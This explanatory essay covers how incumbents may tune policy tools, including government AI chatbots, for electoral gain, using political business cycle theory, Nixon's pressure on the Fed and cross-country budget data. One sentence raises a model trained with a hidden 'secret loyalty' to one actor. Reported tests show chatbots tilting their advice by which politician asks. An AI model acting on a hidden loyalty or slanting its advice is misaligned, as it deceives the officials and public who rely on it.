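# Detecting when AI-assisted policy tools are being tuned to help incumbents

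## What tuning a policy tool for the incumbent means

A policy tool here means any model, formula or AI system whose output officials use to choose, time or justify a policy. For example, a central bank uses an inflation forecast to help set interest rates, a welfare ministry scores households to decide which qualify for help, and officials increasingly ask an AI system to compare options or draft advice. Tuning such a tool means changing its goal, inputs, internal formula or instructions so that its output shifts in a chosen direction.

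Most tuning is ordinary maintenance. It becomes a political problem when the incumbent (the person or party in office and seeking to stay there) controls the tool and the shift improves their chances at the next election. People have suspected incumbents of tuning interest rates, budgets, official statistics, eligibility scores and electoral maps in this way. The suspicion has only recently extended to AI tools, but the economic theory of why incumbents would do this is about fifty years old.

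### Why manipulation before an election can pay

A tax cut funded by borrowing leaves people with more money within weeks or months, but the debt has to be repaid later. If an election falls in between, the incumbent gets credit for the tax cut before having to deal with the debt. Voters can't easily tell whether they have more money because the government is managing the economy well or because it is borrowing against future revenue.

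Voters seem to respond to the recent past. Drazen (2001), in *The Political Business Cycle after 25 Years*, reports the economist Ray Fair's finding that in US presidential elections from 1916 to 1976, 1% more growth in the election year raised the incumbent party's vote by about 1%. Fair also found that voters hardly looked back further than a year or two.

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, published the first formal model of how a government might exploit this in 1975. His voters look backwards in two ways. They judge the government on recent performance, and they expect future inflation to resemble past inflation. Dubois (2016), in *Political Business Cycles 40 Years after Nordhaus*, boils the model down to two periods, with an election at the end of the second. Output in each period is

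$$Y = \bar{Y} + \gamma(\pi - \pi^e)$$

so it rises above its normal level $\bar{Y}$ only when inflation $\pi$ exceeds the inflation people expected, $\pi^e$, and people expect whatever they saw in the period before. The government's score with voters in each period is

$$V = -l(\tilde{Y} - Y)^2 - m\pi$$

where $\tilde{Y}$ is the output that voters would like (somewhat above normal), and $l$ and $m$ measure how much they mind missing it and how much they mind inflation. On polling day the second period counts in full. The first counts only $1/(1+\rho)$ as much, where $\rho$ is the rate at which voters forget.

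Some round numbers show what follows. Let $\gamma$, $l$ and $\rho$ be 1 and $m$ be 2, put desired output two units above normal, and start with inflation at 4. A government that holds inflation at 4 throughout scores −18. It does better, −16.5, if it squeezes inflation down to 3 after taking office, which costs a unit of output, and lets it back up to 4 before the vote, which lifts output a unit above normal. Inflation ends where it began, but voters remember the boom at full strength and the slump at half. (With $\rho$ at zero, the best plan drops the slump and keeps the boom, because the inflation that the boom leaves behind still does its damage after the vote.)

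Economists call it a political business cycle when a government engineers a rise in growth or a fall in unemployment before an election, with the harm coming later. Richard Nixon's conduct before the 1972 US election is the best-known suspected case.

Drazen raises three objections to the model. An American president does not control the Federal Reserve. The model leaves out taxes and spending, which figure in some notorious episodes. And a voter who has lived through one such cycle should expect the slump and punish the government for the boom instead of rewarding it. The early tests of the model that Dubois lists had mixed results, and Drazen found little support in the wider literature for a pre-election cycle in growth or unemployment in the United States or other developed economies.

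Rogoff and Sibert (1988), in *Elections and Macroeconomic Policy Cycles*, did away with the forgetful voter. Their voters are rational and understand the government's incentives. What they lack is up-to-date knowledge of how competent the government is, where competence means needing less revenue to deliver the same services:

$$G = \varepsilon + \tau + \Delta$$

Here $G$ is the fixed cost of services and $\varepsilon$ is competence. Voters see the tax bill, $\tau$, before the election. The last term, $\Delta$, is seigniorage, the revenue a government gets by creating money. It distorts the economy, and voters see it only after they have voted. A low tax bill could therefore mean high competence or a shortfall that $\Delta$ will have to cover, and only the government knows which. The government puts weight $x$ on winning and $1-x$ on avoiding the damage from $\Delta$.

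In the equilibrium that Rogoff and Sibert derive, voters allow for the government's temptation to set taxes too low before an election, and they work out its competence exactly from the tax bill. The government still sets taxes too low, because voters would mistake an undistorted bill for the lowered bill of a less competent government. Incumbents of middling competence distort taxes the most. The least competent possible incumbent does not distort them at all, and no incumbent does in years without an election. A rise in popularity leads an incumbent of low competence to distort taxes more, so popularity does not reliably prevent the problem.

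Rogoff (1990), in *Equilibrium Political Budget Cycles*, shifted the emphasis from output and inflation to fiscal policy. In this model, the incumbent uses the budget to look competent. This produces a political budget cycle, in which taxes, spending and deficits swing before an election and the costs come afterwards. Drazen judged that fiscal explanations fit the data much better than monetary ones, and cross-country studies have measured the size of the swings. Nordhaus (1989), in *Alternative Approaches to the Political Business Cycle*, questioned the premise that governments learn of their own competence before the public does, remarking that politicians are often the last to discover their own incompetence.

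Rogoff and Sibert (1988) assume that no watchdog gives voters free, complete and unbiased information. If voters knew the government's competence when they voted, the government would have no incentive to cheat. Voters in the model always learn the truth one period later, but in the main version, where they do not hold past cheating against a party, governments cheat anyway. For detection, then, it matters a great deal whether an outside benchmark (an estimate of the same quantity by someone the government does not control) comes out before or after polling day.

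### Four places where a tool can be bent

Imagine a town council that uses a program to rank streets for resurfacing. The mayor is up for re-election in May and wants the program to help the campaign.

The mayor could start with the objective function, the formula whose value the program makes as large or as small as possible. An honest version might maximise years of road life per pound spent. If the mayor has it maximise the number of streets finished by May instead, the program will recommend thin patches on many streets, without any malfunction. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) gives a real example of how much this choice matters. In December 2025 the US agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, introduced a scheme that pays vendors for using AI to reject "wasteful" requests for treatment quickly.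 Schneier and Sanders point out that the same technology could equally be used to minimise the time it takes to approve necessary care. Economists describe politicians in similar terms. Nordhaus wrote a party's objective as a weighted sum, with weight $\beta$ on the policy results it believes in and $1-\beta$ on its chance of winning. Tuning a tool's objective to help the incumbent amounts to building a lower $\beta$ into the software.

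An incumbent can also tune the tool through its input data. Suppose the council surveys the closely fought wards straight after the winter frosts, when potholes are at their worst, and the safe wards in August. The close wards then look worse than they are and move up the list. An auditor could not detect this by reading the program, because the bias comes from the timing of the surveys.

Or the mayor could leave the data alone and change the formula or model that turns them into a ranking, say by doubling the points for streets on a bus route because the bus routes run through friendly neighbourhoods. A change like this can show up in the output, and outsiders can sometimes recover the formula if the government publishes enough results. When the Trump administration announced its tariffs in April 2025, outside observers worked backwards from the published rates to a formula that would produce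 them. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, by AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that studies automated decisions, reports that several chatbots offered the same formula when users asked them how to solve trade deficits, which led to the suspicion that officials had got it from one. AlgorithmWatch concedes that this can't be proved, and the episode does not show any tuning for votes.

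The last place where tuning can happen is the choice of which outputs to publish, and when. The council could run the program twenty times with slightly different settings and release the run that the mayor likes best. It could announce the resurfacing list in April and the rise in local taxes in June. The government in Rogoff and Sibert's model does something similar, sending out a flattering tax bill before the vote and revealing the shortfall afterwards. Every published number could be true, so the evidence is in the unreleased runs or the timing of the announcements.

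### Manipulation and responsiveness

There is nothing wrong with wanting votes in a democracy. In 1957 the political economist Anthony Downs described government as an entrepreneur that sells policies for votes. In the standard theory that grew out of his work, as Nordhaus summarises it, competition for votes pulls parties towards the median voter's preferences. A council that mends more roads because residents complained about them is doing what they elected it to do.

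Changing policy for ideological reasons is not manipulation either. In the political scientist Douglas Hibbs's account, left-wing parties accept higher inflation in return for lower unemployment, and right-wing parties do the reverse, so policy shifts when one party replaces another and much less as an election approaches. A new government that openly resets a tool's objective to match its manifesto is making this kind of ideological change.

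Three working criteria help to mark off manipulation:

- the advice would differ if the election were further off;
- those responsible conceal the reason for the change;
- the gain goes to the office-holder, at the public's cost.

A case that meets all three is about as clear as such cases get. But each of the three is open to dispute, and many real cases will meet only one or two.

Timing can be a misleading sign of tuning. Some advice ought to change in an election year, because floods and recessions can happen in any year. A tool that somebody has tilted permanently, such as a welfare score that favours loyal districts for a whole term, gives the same advice every year, so a check that varied only the election date would miss it. Permanent tilting is a real possibility. Dubois notes that in early models by the economists Bruno Frey and Lawrence Lau, governments are under pressure to stay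 popular all the time, not just before elections.

It is hard to say whether a motive is concealed when everyone can guess it. The voters in Rogoff and Sibert's model know that election-year taxes are too low, as do voters who watch a finance minister announce a giveaway a month before polling day. Whether to call that manipulation or just bad policy is partly a matter of definition. Sincere belief is a harder case, because a minister who truly believes that tax cuts pay for themselves, and has the forecasting model adjusted to match, is hiding nothing. The economist Charles Schultze, in comments that Nordhaus takes up, suggested that parties work with different models of reality, and that these models tend to fit the policies the parties already prefer.

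Hibbs's two parties would disagree about whether a pre-election boom harmed the public on balance, since they weigh inflation and unemployment differently. Some of the distortion may also be useful. In the 1988 model, voters learn something true about the government's competence from the tax bill, so a rule that banned pre-election tax cuts could leave them less well informed. Rogoff considers whether proposals to damp the cycle would make people better off.

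Even the office-holder's gain is uncertain. Dubois cites 2008 work by Adi Brender and Allan Drazen, which found that pre-election deficits do not improve the odds of re-election, and 2011 work by Toke Aidt and colleagues, which found that higher election-year spending goes with wider margins over the main opponent. It seems best to apply this criterion to the gain the incumbent sought, so that a failed attempt to win an election with a doctored forecast still counts.

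### The AI tools that governments use

Most AI systems that now help with advice and drafting are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to reply to a request, called the prompt. The texts and examples a model learns from are its training data. Training adjusts the model's weights, usually billions of numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into an answer. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that an operator places ahead of the user's question, usually where the user can't see them.

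Anyone who controls one of these can tune the tool, and several parties often have control at once. Redbox, a British government chatbot, was a layer of software around outside companies' models, so the people who ran it could write its instructions but could not change the models' weights. Switzerland's GovGPT uses Meta's openly available LLaMA model, which a government could retrain. A company that trains a model could in principle give it a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one actor's interests, without the government knowing.

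Government use of AI tools is widespread and changes quickly. According to AlgorithmWatch, which looked at Britain, Germany and Switzerland, Redbox had more than 6,000 users and handled 30,000 messages a week in the summer of 2025. It could format information as a Cabinet note. By October its makers were winding it down, partly because Microsoft's Copilot had become freely available to many departments. The Cabinet Office was moving to Google's Gemini, and the Ministry of Justice had arranged ChatGPT accounts for 2,500 civil servants. The three governments also use AI for statistical analysis and modelling. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said he tried an AI tool on a pensions bill and it offered specific wording.

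The push continued through 2026. In June, British deputy prime minister David Lammy said that AI would save the Ministry of Justice "thousands of days" of staff time (Civil Service World, *Lammy*, 2026). *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026) reports that Irish civil servants may use certain AI tools, but not to generate answers for members of parliament or the media. In November, a paper for an Irish Cabinet committee nonetheless urged ministers to treat AI as a catalyst for rethinking how government operates (The Irish Times, *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told*, 2026).

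These tools can favour a politician without anyone having tuned them to do so. AlgorithmWatch gave a language model two emails about AI regulation, one from the office of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, and one from that of Merz, a Christian Democrat, and asked which position the evidence better supported. The reply to Esken's office said the evidence favoured strong regulation, and the reply to Merz's office said it favoured caution, both with "medium" confidence. AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician. But the emails also expressed different worries, and each reply matched the worries in its email, so those worries may have caused the reversal instead of the politician's name.

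A second trial comes closer to a proper paired test, where an investigator runs a tool twice on inputs that differ in one fact. The same argument for nuclear power scored 0.78 out of 1 for strength when the prompt attributed it to a university economics institute, and 0.58 when the prompt attributed it to a foundation known for opposing nuclear power. These trials were small, and a similar change made no such difference in others. Still, the results complicate the search for tuning, because an investigator who finds a slanted answer also has to show that somebody put the slant there.

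Neither AlgorithmWatch nor Schneier and Sanders report a documented case of a government tuning an AI policy adviser for electoral gain. That is weak reassurance, because outsiders see so little of how governments use AI. Through a freedom of information request, New Scientist obtained seven questions that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT. The government rejected later, broader requests as "vexatious". Germany's digital ministry told AlgorithmWatch that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had not used AI chatbots as minister, although he had told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spent an hour or two a day with one to structure his thoughts.

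For now, the older cases of manipulated budgets, statistics, scores and maps are evidence by analogy. The analogy is strongest on motive, since incumbents want the same thing from a chatbot as from a spreadsheet. It is weaker on the traces that tuning leaves. Observers could work out a tariff formula from a public list of rates, but a chatbot's advice reaches a minister as a few paragraphs of prose that people outside the office rarely get to read.

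## Nixon and the Federal Reserve before the 1972 election

Richard Nixon's dealings with the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also took place mostly out of public view, but he secretly taped his conversations. *How Richard Nixon Pressured Arthur Burns* (Abrams, 2006) transcribes the ones about monetary policy from the year or so before the 1972 election.

In March 1960, during Nixon's first run for president, Arthur Burns, an economist and authority on business cycles, warned him that the economy would probably dip before the election. Burns urged looser credit and more defence spending, but President Eisenhower's cabinet rejected the idea. Unemployment rose, and Nixon partly blamed it for his defeat. After he became president, he made Burns chairman of the Federal Reserve. John Ehrlichman, Nixon's domestic policy aide, later described a meeting in October 1969 at which Nixon told Burns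 that he was counting on him to prevent a recession. By Ehrlichman's account, Nixon also joked about "the myth of the autonomous Fed" and suggested that Burns pass messages through Ehrlichman for the sake of appearances.

A recession came anyway, from December 1969 to November 1970, and unemployment was still around 6% in late 1971.

### The tapes

The Fed had two interest rates to work with. The discount rate is what it charges banks that borrow from it. The federal funds rate is what banks charge each other for overnight loans, and the Fed steers it through the Federal Open Market Committee. Lower rates and a faster-growing money supply encourage borrowing and spending, usually after some months.

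On 10 October 1971 Nixon told Burns that he didn't want to "go out of town fast", apparently meaning that he didn't want to lose the election. Burns replied that banks already had plenty of money to lend. When Nixon asked whether the country was stuck with a recession in 1972, Burns predicted a recovery.

A month later Burns told the president by phone that the Fed was cutting the discount rate that day from 5% to 4.75%. On 10 December he called again to report a second cut, to 4.5%, and said it would put the committee on notice that he wanted "more aggressive steps" at its meeting four days later. Nixon told him to "kick 'em in the rump a little". Unemployment had just risen slightly to 6%, and Burns now said time was getting short.

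The committee voted unanimously for an easier policy on 14 December, but the minutes record a good deal of unease. One board member voted yes with "serious doubts". Alfred Hayes, the vice chairman, urged great caution about any further easing and was surprised that the board had cut the discount rate without waiting for the meeting. Only four of the twelve regional reserve banks had adopted the lower rate by then.

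On Christmas Eve Nixon asked George Shultz, his budget director, whether they had pushed Burns on the money supply about as far as they could. Shultz thought they would have to "keep after him". He also thought it had helped to discuss with Burns how appointments to the Fed's board worked, "so that he sees that he doesn't have complete control". The president nominates the board's members, and Nixon said he wasn't going to let Burns "name his people". Nixon never nominated Frederic Malek, apparently Burns's first choice for a vacancy.

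In the most revealing exchange, recorded on 14 February 1972 on a tape that is garbled in places, Nixon reminded Burns that monetary policy works with a lag, as Burns had often said himself. "I really don't care what you do in April," Nixon went on, because only policy before then could hurt him in November. He understood that easier money after the spring would reach the economy too late to win votes, so he was not interested in it. This is an unusually clear case of policy advice that depends on the date of an election.

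Nixon and Shultz still suspected Burns of holding back. Just before that conversation, Nixon had told Shultz that "war is going to be declared" if Burns did not come round. Their suspicion arose partly because they were watching M1, which counts cash and checking accounts, rather than M2, which adds savings deposits. M1 had grown at an annual rate of only 4.6% in the second half of 1971, which Nixon called an "awful dry spell". But over 1971 as a whole, M1 grew by 6.8% and M2 by 13.4%. Burns told Nixon that the economist Milton Friedman now thought M2 was the more important of the two.

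Abrams suggests that the White House might have pressed Burns less if it had followed M2. By mid-February even M1 was growing at an annual rate of 10%, so Nixon was still pushing for fast money growth when it was already happening. An incumbent who misreads the effect of a manipulation can easily overdo it.

Abrams gives these figures for the period, in percent:

| | Jan 1970 | Jan 1971 | Jan 1972 | Nov 1972 | Nov 1973 |
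|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal funds rate | 8.71 | 4.82 | 4.05 | 5.06 | 9.71 |
| Discount rate | 6.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Unemployment | 3.9 | 5.9 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 4.8 |

Most of the fall in the federal funds rate came in 1970, during the recession, when a central bank would normally cut. The later fall, from 5.32% in October 1971 to 3.43% in mid-February 1972, is suspicious because the recession had been over for about a year. Abrams puts growth in real GDP (output adjusted for inflation) at 2.8% in 1971 and 7.7% in 1972. Nixon won the 1972 election in a landslide, and a new recession began a year later. Consumer prices rose 3.6% in 1972, 9.6% in 1973 and 11.8% in 1974.

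This order of events roughly matches Nordhaus's model, with the boom before the vote and the harm after it. Besides money growth, the end of price controls contributed to the inflation. The government had frozen wages and prices in August 1971 and kept controls on them throughout 1972. When it lifted the controls in 1973, prices they had held down could catch up.

### Did Burns yield or agree?

The tapes leave little doubt about what Nixon wanted. They are much less clear about why Burns supplied it.

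There is a fair case that Burns gave in to Nixon. He had published a book on the dangers of inflation in 1957, yet in 1971 he loosened monetary policy despite high inflation and the doubts of senior colleagues. In March 1971 he wrote in his private diary that Nixon would "do anything to be reelected", and that autumn he noted a "stern letter" from the president telling him to expand the money supply.

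Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, adds two pieces of statistical evidence. In the last quarter of 1971, policy was more than one and a half percentage points looser than the Fed's usual response to its own economic forecasts implied, based on estimates by the economists Christina and David Romer. Dissents on the committee also changed direction after the election. Of the 22 dissents between Burns's arrival and November 1972, 20 favoured tighter policy, while 12 of the 17 between the election and Nixon's resignation favoured easier policy.

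The case that Burns agreed with Nixon rests on what Burns thought caused inflation. He told Congress in August 1971 that slack in the economy was no longer slowing price rises as it used to. The economist Robert Hetzel argued in 1998 that Burns blamed inflation on forces such as union power. If that was the cause, wage and price controls were the right treatment and the Fed was free to concentrate on unemployment. Burns had been calling for such controls since May 1970, when Nixon opposed them, which a merely obedient chairman would not have done. Many reputable economists also thought that unemployment of 6% left the economy plenty of room to expand.

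Neither of Drechsel's statistics can show whether Burns gave in to pressure or sincerely changed his mind about inflation. In either case, he would have departed from the Fed's usual pattern and drawn dissents from colleagues who had not changed their minds. His advice of 1960 is ambiguous too, since he recommended easing before an election when no president was pressuring him. Drechsel thinks that Burns gave in but concedes that the diary contains no "smoking gun", and Abrams doubts that anyone will ever know for certain. Perhaps the most likely answer is some of both, since it is easier to give in to pressure to do something you were already inclined to do.

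### Measuring what the pressure did

Drechsel mainly wanted to estimate how this kind of pressure affects the economy, and began by counting contacts between presidents and the Fed. A National Archives employee posted to the White House keeps a minute-by-minute log of the president's day, and these logs are available from Franklin Roosevelt onwards. Drechsel searched them from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings, calls, meals and other encounters with Fed officials, 92% of them with the chair. Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had 6.

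Contact between a president and the Fed chair doesn't by itself prove pressure. A president might call the chair during a recession to find out what is going on. If prices or output then changed, the recession could have caused both the call and the change.

To separate the two, Drechsel used a statistical model called a structural vector autoregression, which in outline is

$$y_t = c + B_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + B_8 y_{t-8} + A\varepsilon_t$$

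Here $y_t$ is a list of six quantities in quarter $t$: the number of contacts, a short-term interest rate, the price level, output, government spending and the deficit. The constants $c$ and the $B$ terms predict each quantity from the previous eight quarters of all six. Whatever they fail to predict comes from $\varepsilon_t$, a set of separate shocks to the economy, and $A$ determines how much each shock moves each quantity. The researcher can estimate the $B$ terms from the data alone, but many versions of $A$ fit the data equally well, so choosing among them requires outside knowledge.

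Drechsel imposed two conditions. First, a political pressure shock had to raise the number of contacts, lower the interest rate and raise prices when it hit. Second, it had to explain more of the jump in contacts in the second half of 1971 than all the other shocks combined. The historical record supports the second condition, since Nixon and Burns had 17 contacts in each quarter of that period, and the tapes and the diary give good reason to think the election prompted them. Drechsel kept the versions of the model that met both conditions and traced the effects of a pressure shock over the following years.

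Ten extra contacts in a quarter lower interest rates by about one percentage point and leave prices about 4% higher after several years. Nixon had 34 contacts in six months. The headline result is that half of that pressure, or 17 contacts in six months, raises prices by about 7% over a decade (1.7 times 4%). An earlier summary by Drechsel put the figure at more than 8%. At 4% per ten contacts, Nixon's full 34 would have added roughly 14%, in a decade when US prices doubled.

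Output does not rise after a political pressure shock, although an ordinary interest rate cut raises it for a while in the same model. Drechsel's explanation is that people notice the political pressure and come to expect inflation. In a long-running survey of professional economists, expected inflation was about four points higher five or six years after a pressure shock, compared with about one point higher after an ordinary cut of the same size.

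I would be wrong to treat the 7% as a precise measurement, and there are several reasons for caution.

The calculation assumes that every extra contact was pressure. The range of plausible estimates is wide, and the price effect weakens if the data start in 1951, when the Fed gained formal independence from the Treasury. Prices rise in the first two quarters by assumption, so the finding is how large the rise is and how long it lasts. The range for output is so wide that "no gain" means only that the method could not detect one. Because Drechsel assumes that Nixon's pressure worked, the result is not evidence of whether Burns yielded.

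Drechsel checked some obvious alternatives. The United States stopped converting dollars into gold in August 1971, which could have raised prices on its own. But when Drechsel left out the contacts and looked for any inflationary shock from late 1971, the effect on prices was brief. Adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s as a second episode gave results similar to the original.

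The economy grew 7.7% in 1972, but it was already recovering from a recession, and much of the boom may have come without any help from Burns. His help may therefore have added less to growth than Nixon thought, while adding a lot to later inflation. Nixon would still have sought it, because he believed it worked.

### Central bank independence as a deterrent

The usual remedy is to insulate interest rate decisions from politicians. *By Loyalty and Leverage* (Cain, 2026) explains that at the Fed, seven governors with 14-year terms vote on rates alongside five of the twelve regional bank presidents. Studies comparing countries have found that prices are more stable where central banks are more independent. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because countries that particularly dislike inflation may also be the ones that choose independent central banks.

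Abrams reports that most studies found no sign of the Fed loosening policy before presidential elections. One exception, a study by Abrams and Plamen Iossifov, found this loosening only when the president and the Fed chair belonged to the same party, as Nixon and Burns did.

After adjusting for inflation, growth and unemployment, Cain found that the federal funds rate was 0.13 percentage points lower in presidential election years than in other years, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.52 lower to 0.26 higher. The Fed typically moves its rate by 0.25 percentage points, so this test could easily miss a politically motivated cut. Cain also looked at the interest rates that individual officials projected between 2008 and 2016. The chair's projections were slightly lower after more meetings with the president, which fits with Nixon's choice to pressure the chair. There was no clear pattern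 for most other governors.

By 1971 the Fed had been formally independent for twenty years, but this did not protect it from Nixon, who put personal pressure on its chairman, Arthur Burns. William Safire, one of Nixon's speechwriters, later described a stream of anonymous leaks against Burns, including a plan to enlarge the Fed's board so that Nixon could appoint a majority, and a false story that Burns had asked for a large pay rise. In late 1965 President Johnson had summoned an earlier chair, William McChesney Martin, to his ranch and allegedly assaulted him. Martin reportedly did not give in, but a safeguard that depends on the chair's nerve is not very reliable.

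Long terms also protect the Fed less than they seem to. According to Cain's figures, governors have served seven years on average, mostly because they resign early, which gives presidents more vacancies to fill. Congress can also change the Fed's powers at any time. Abrams concluded that the Fed should follow an explicit rule instead of relying on its own discretion. Other critics object to independence itself, arguing that it lets unelected officials make decisions that favour some groups over others.

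Drechsel's model indicates further political pressure on the Fed under Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter, though the historical record for them is thinner, and almost none in the 1990s. The Fed was formally independent throughout, but by the 1990s both parties had come to believe in leaving it alone. This suggests that the norm deterred pressure more than the law did.

### The Fed in 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump broke with that norm openly. He repeatedly demanded lower rates, and his administration accused Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, of mortgage fraud, which she denies. In 2026 the Justice Department opened an investigation into Jerome Powell, then the chair. The Federal Reserve (2025) had cut rates in September 2025, citing growing risks to employment, and did so again in December. Again, we can't tell from the timing whether officials yielded to pressure or agreed that rates should fall.

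In June 2026 the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to block Trump from removing Cook for the time being (Raw Story, *Trump loses Supreme Court case over firing of Federal Reserve governor*, 2026). ABC News' *Supreme Court blocks Trump, for now, from firing Fed Board member* (2026) reports that the court ruled against him because he had not given her the protections she was entitled to. On the same day the court upheld his firings of the heads of other independent agencies (Sherman, *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*, 2026). The Fed therefore narrowly kept its legal protection, as an exception among independent agencies.

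By then Kevin Warsh, Trump's own nominee, had replaced Powell. The Federal Reserve left rates alone in July, though three members of its rate-setting committee voted for a rise (Federal Reserve, 2026). Trump, meanwhile, threatened to halt trade with countries that sell more to the United States than they buy from it unless rates came down. On 16 September, seven weeks before the midterm elections, the committee voted unanimously to raise its target by a quarter point, to between 3.75% and 4%. It was the first rise since 2023 (Irwin, 2026, *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era*), and inflation had been above the Fed's 2% target for nearly six years. Trump called it "a raise against Trump" (Pringle, 2026, *It's a raise against Trump*), but he kept defending Warsh and blamed a "hostile" board (Carter, 2026, *Trump rips 'hostile' Fed board after interest rate hike but defends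 Warsh*).

The committee then held rates steady on 28 October, six days before the vote. Cook and one colleague wanted another rise. Irwin (2026), in *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents*, noted that the White House was preparing a hearing on whether to dismiss Cook.

The Fed raised rates in September, just before an election, even though the president who had picked its chair had publicly demanded the opposite and backed his demands with threats to people's jobs. This is a weaker test of whether pressure works than it first appears, because by the reasoning Nixon gave Burns, a September decision comes too late to change growth or jobs by November. The decisions that could have helped Trump's party were the December 2025 cut and the months of steady rates that followed, and nobody outside the Fed can yet say what it would have done then without the pressure.

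Markets had also fully expected a rise by September, according to the minutes of the July meeting (Federal Reserve, 2026). Backing down would therefore have damaged Warsh's credibility. Being seen to resist Trump may even have had economic benefits. Irwin points out that a rise could help keep long-term borrowing costs steady if it convinced investors that the Fed was independent.

### How Nixon's pressure came to light

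Voters in 1972 knew something about the quarrel between Nixon and Burns, but not enough to judge it. A Wall Street Journal headline in July 1971 reported a widening rift between them, which would have suggested to most readers that Burns was resisting.

Safire published his account in 1975, three years after the election. The political scientist Edward Tufte wrote about the episode in 1978, and Ehrlichman's memoir followed in 1982. Abrams's transcripts appeared in 2006, 34 years after the election, and Burns's diary became public in 2008.

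The evidence came from Nixon's tapes, Burns's diary, the minutes of the December 1971 meeting and the president's daily logs. Nobody created these records to detect presidential pressure on the Fed, and the two most damaging were private records kept by the men involved. Researchers will have to wait for the equivalent records from 2025 and 2026. The Fed releases full transcripts of its rate-setting meetings after five years, so those for September 2026 are due in late 2031 at the earliest. The daily logs for Trump's presidency are not yet available.

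## Election-year budgets in cross-country data

Few incumbents tape their conversations as Nixon did, so an investigator looking into a suspicious budget usually has only the public accounts. One country's accounts rarely show whether the election was the cause, because a deficit can grow before an election for other reasons. Economists have therefore looked for political budget cycles across many countries, hoping that the other reasons will cancel out.

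### How the test works

The raw material is a panel, meaning the same budget figures for many countries over many years. A typical equation comes from de Haan, Ohnsorge and Yu (2023), in *Election-Induced Fiscal Policy Cycles in Emerging Market and Developing Economies*, who studied up to 104 countries:

$$f_{it} = \beta_0 f_{i,t-1} + \beta_1 E_{it} + \beta_2 X_{it} + \mu_i + \tau_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

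Here $f_{it}$ is a budget figure for country $i$ in year $t$, such as the primary deficit (the deficit before interest payments on existing debt) as a share of GDP, and $E_{it}$ indicates how close an election is. The researchers want to estimate $\beta_1$, how far the budget figure moves around an election after allowing for the other terms in the equation. The error term $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the part of the budget figure that the equation doesn't explain.

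Most of the other terms control for innocent explanations. The country term $\mu_i$ absorbs permanent differences between countries, so a country that always overspends does not count as evidence of a budget cycle. The year term $\tau_t$ absorbs anything that hit every country at once. Without it, the pandemic could look like a budget cycle because many countries voted in 2020. Last year's figure, $f_{i,t-1}$, allows for inertia, since governments often budget several years ahead. $X_{it}$ contains growth, inflation, income per person and public debt. Growth is especially important because tax receipts fall and benefit payments rise in a recession without any change in policy.

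Budgets follow the calendar year, but elections can happen in any month. If a country votes in March, most of the run-up falls in the previous year, and a yes-or-no marker for the election year would mostly measure what happened in the nine months after the vote. De Haan and colleagues therefore give the election year a value of $M/12$, where $M$ is the month of the vote, and the year before it $(12-M)/12$. A March election counts as 0.25 in its own year and 0.75 in the year before.

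Election timing can also distort the results. In many parliamentary systems a government can call an early election, and it is likely to do so when the economy is strong and the polls are good. The economy then influences the election date, which is the reverse of the effect being studied. Researchers usually address this by dropping every election that took place earlier or later than the rules required. When de Haan and colleagues did this, they lost 19 countries for lack of data, but their estimate for the deficit hardly changed.

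None of these steps can establish a motive. A positive $\beta_1$ means that budgets loosen before elections on average, but we cannot infer from it that any particular finance minister loosened a budget to win.

### How large the cycles are

In 2006 the economists Min Shi and Jakob Svensson published an influential study of 85 countries between 1975 and 1995. According to de Haan and colleagues, it found that deficits rose by almost 1% of GDP in election years, and by more in developing countries than in industrial ones. Shi and Svensson argued that politicians in developing countries gain more from staying in power and face fewer well-informed voters.

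Adi Brender and Allan Drazen argued in 2005 that manipulation works best on voters with little experience of elections, which would concentrate budget cycles in new democracies. Later evidence is divided. Shmuel's 2020 study of 119 countries found the largest cycles in new democracies and mildly autocratic countries, and no significant cycle in established democracies. De Haan and colleagues compared the first four elections of each new democracy with later ones and found no difference. However, their sample leaves out the rich countries, where the contrast with long-established democracies might be sharpest.

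Their own main results cover 1993 to 2022. The figures below are percentages of GDP:

| | Average | Change around an election |
|---|---|---|
| Primary deficit | 0.6 | +0.6 |
| Primary spending | 23 | +0.5 |
| Government wage bill | 6.1 | +0.1 |
| Indirect taxes (such as sales taxes) | 11 | −0.3 |

Each change is small, but together they roughly double the average primary deficit. The changes occur mostly in the 12 months before the vote.

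Non-democratic governments ran about two-fifths of the elections in the sample, and their budgets loosened about as much as those of democracies. This is odd if governments loosen budgets to win close races. One explanation in the literature is that autocrats want to win by a wide margin, to show rivals how much support they have.

The deficit also did not fall significantly in the year after the vote. Spending fell back at least partly, but about half of that drop came from cuts to public investment. De Haan and colleagues conclude that deficits ratchet up from one election to the next. That may slightly overstate the result, because they tested for a reversal only in the following 12 months, and failing to detect one does not show that none occurred.

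Budget cycles are harder to find in the European Union because its members are richer and must follow common budget rules. Afonso, Alves and Leal (2026), in *Exploring Political Budget Cycles in the EU-27*, used quarterly data for 2000 to 2024 and found that primary spending rose by 0.49% of GDP in the election quarter and the three before it, with no detectable change in revenue. About three-fifths of the increase was in a residual category made up largely of transfers and support programmes. The rest was public investment, public-sector pay and day-to-day purchases. Investment began to speed up at least a year and a half before the vote, so a check that covered only the election year would miss the start.

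Afonso and colleagues also estimated separate effects for regular elections and for early ones, which they defined as those held at least two quarters ahead of schedule. Spending rose before regular elections but did not rise significantly before early ones. The researchers think this is because early elections usually follow a government's collapse, which leaves no time to put new measures through the annual budget.

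The contrast between scheduled and early elections is stronger evidence of manipulation than the average rise in spending. If spending rose simply because governments lose control of it towards the end of their time in office, it should rise before early elections too. A rise that appears only when the government knew the date in advance looks planned. The evidence is not conclusive, because a modest rise before early elections could easily go undetected if the data include few of them.

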